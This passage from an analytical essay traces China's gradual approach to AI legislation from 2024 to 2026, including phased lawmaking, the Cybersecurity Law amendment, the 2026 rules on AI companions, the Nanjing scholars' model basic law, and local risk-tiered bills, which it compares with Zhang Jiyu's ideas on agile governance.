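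Zhang Linghan prefers not to rank every danger at the start. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？*, Zhang Linghan (2024) wanted a law of general principles that promotes development, which the legislature would complete step by step. By 2026 Zhang Linghan was arguing that good governance may depend less on a grand design than on the capacity to respond to risks, experiment and refine the rules. This is close to Zhang Jiyu's emphasis on capacity. But Zhang Linghan's method responds to observable risks and leaves hypothetical ones aside, so regulators may act only after the first accident, which is harder to accept for a model that could help someone make a weapon than for a shopping algorithm.

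### The legislature slows down, 2024–2025

On July 11, 2024, before Zhang Jiyu's article appeared, Wang Hongyu gave a speech on the planned AI law. Wang headed the research office of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission. According to a summary in Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Wang said that people should not exaggerate AI's early risks and that failing to develop was the greatest threat to *anquan*. The term is probably better translated as "security" here, because the speech dwelt on competition between great powers.

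Wang proposed legislating in phases. Courts and legislators would first extend existing law to cover new problems, such as the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would make rules for particular applications, and the legislature would pass "small, fast, and nimble" laws or amend old ones where the need was urgent. A general AI law would deal only with common, basic questions, because different uses need different risk classes and liability rules.

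Wang's inclusive, prudent and development-minded approach resembles Zhang's principles. But Wang warned that too much concern for safety could hold back development, while Zhang made the capacity for safe development the first task. The summary of Wang's speech also contains nothing like the insurance or rewards for good conduct that Zhang proposed.

The State Council's plan for 2024 again listed a draft AI law. The 2025 plan, published in May, referred only to advancing "legislative work for the healthy development of AI". According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Linghan argued in two newspaper essays that the approach was changing and had not stalled. On this reading, the government would put AI clauses into other laws, pass small targeted rules, and build towards comprehensive legislation later. This is roughly what Zhang Jiyu means by agile governance, but it postponed the statute that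 Zhang Jiyu's safe harbour would probably need.

### New clauses and a rule on AI companions

On October 28, 2025, the legislature added the first important AI clause by amending the Cybersecurity Law. Under the new Article 20, the state supports AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improves ethics rules, and strengthens risk monitoring and oversight. The amended law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to China Daily. Article 20 is perhaps the closest of this period's measures to "enabling" governance, because it pairs help for developers with better supervision. However, it creates no new duties for AI developers, as AI Safety in China pointed out, and it contains none of Zhang's institutions.

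Regulators went further on April 2, 2026, when ten institutions led by the industry ministry issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to have ethics committees review AI projects before they start. Certain high-risk projects need an additional review by experts, so a ministerial rule already contains a simple risk tier.

On April 10 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They had published a draft only the previous December. The final version, in force since July 15, differs from the draft in several ways, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) set out:

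- The draft covered all human-like AI, but the final rules exempt tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants.
- A human no longer has to take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. The provider must instead intervene as necessary and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they need parental consent for users under 14.

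The agencies took only four months to go from draft to final text, and they loosened some duties while tightening others, which resembles agile governance as Zhang and many others use the term. Companies would have found it hard to provide human takeover at scale, but dropping the requirement also removed a safeguard for people in danger. The newsletter's account includes no lighter duties for providers with good records, which Zhang's dynamic supervision would require.

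### A short basic law, and a bill still to come

The day before the companion rules came out, scholars at Nanjing University Law School released a third academic model for the AI law. Their "AI Basic Law" is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the earlier drafts, and leaves most details to later rules. Chen Kun, its lead author, had earlier argued for a basic law alongside separate statutes on risk, innovation and the public sector.

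The Nanjing group nevertheless put risk tiers in the basic law itself. Article 25 bans uses such as terrorism, large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Article 26 defines high-risk activities, including those that affect people's lives or fundamental rights, and AI used in courts, schools, hiring or healthcare. It also covers systems whose capacity for "social mobilization" or spreading content widely could cause systemic risk. That last category is so broad that a company could hardly tell whether its product was included until a regulator decided. A short law with adjustable details would suit Zhang's agile governance, but there is nothing like the tiers in Zhang's abstract.

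The same month, two articles in state media opposed a unified national law as premature or too rigid. In May 2026, however, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, and the NPC Standing Committee asked the relevant bodies to research and draft it but set no date for debating it. On July 31 Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, also promised to speed up the AI law and spoke of a "dynamic balance" between development and safety (TMTPost (2026), *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*).

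None of the ten bills announced for the Standing Committee's August session was an AI law, but one, a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, included rules for self-driving cars (People's Daily, 2026). A car would have to pass a test of whether it obeys traffic rules before it could go on the road, and the manufacturer or importer would be penalised for the car's traffic offences. The revision combines legal rules with technical controls, much as Zhang recommends, and fits Wang Hongyu's plan to amend existing laws, which predates Zhang's article.

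Local legislatures have gone further in combining risk tiers with adjustable supervision. According to *AI立法地方探路* (2026) in the state news magazine Outlook (瞭望), the new local bills keep a model that Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted in 2022. Under this model, high-risk applications must be assessed in advance, while others need advance disclosure and control afterwards. The new bills base the tiers on how people use a system. Dong Yulan, an official in Hangzhou, said the authorities would adjust supervision as the technology changed. Bills in Nanjing and Hangzhou also allow limited trials of innovative products whose risks are uncertain.

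These bills come closer to dynamic supervision than the national measures do, and they support the industry with public data, computing power and investment. But people involved in the local work told Outlook that the national legislature must still settle who is liable for harm caused by AI and who has rights in training data. Zhang's safe harbour depends on how those questions are settled. On November 4, 2026, a day after another press conference by the planning agency, Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that work on a "basic, comprehensive" law would speed up, and that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.
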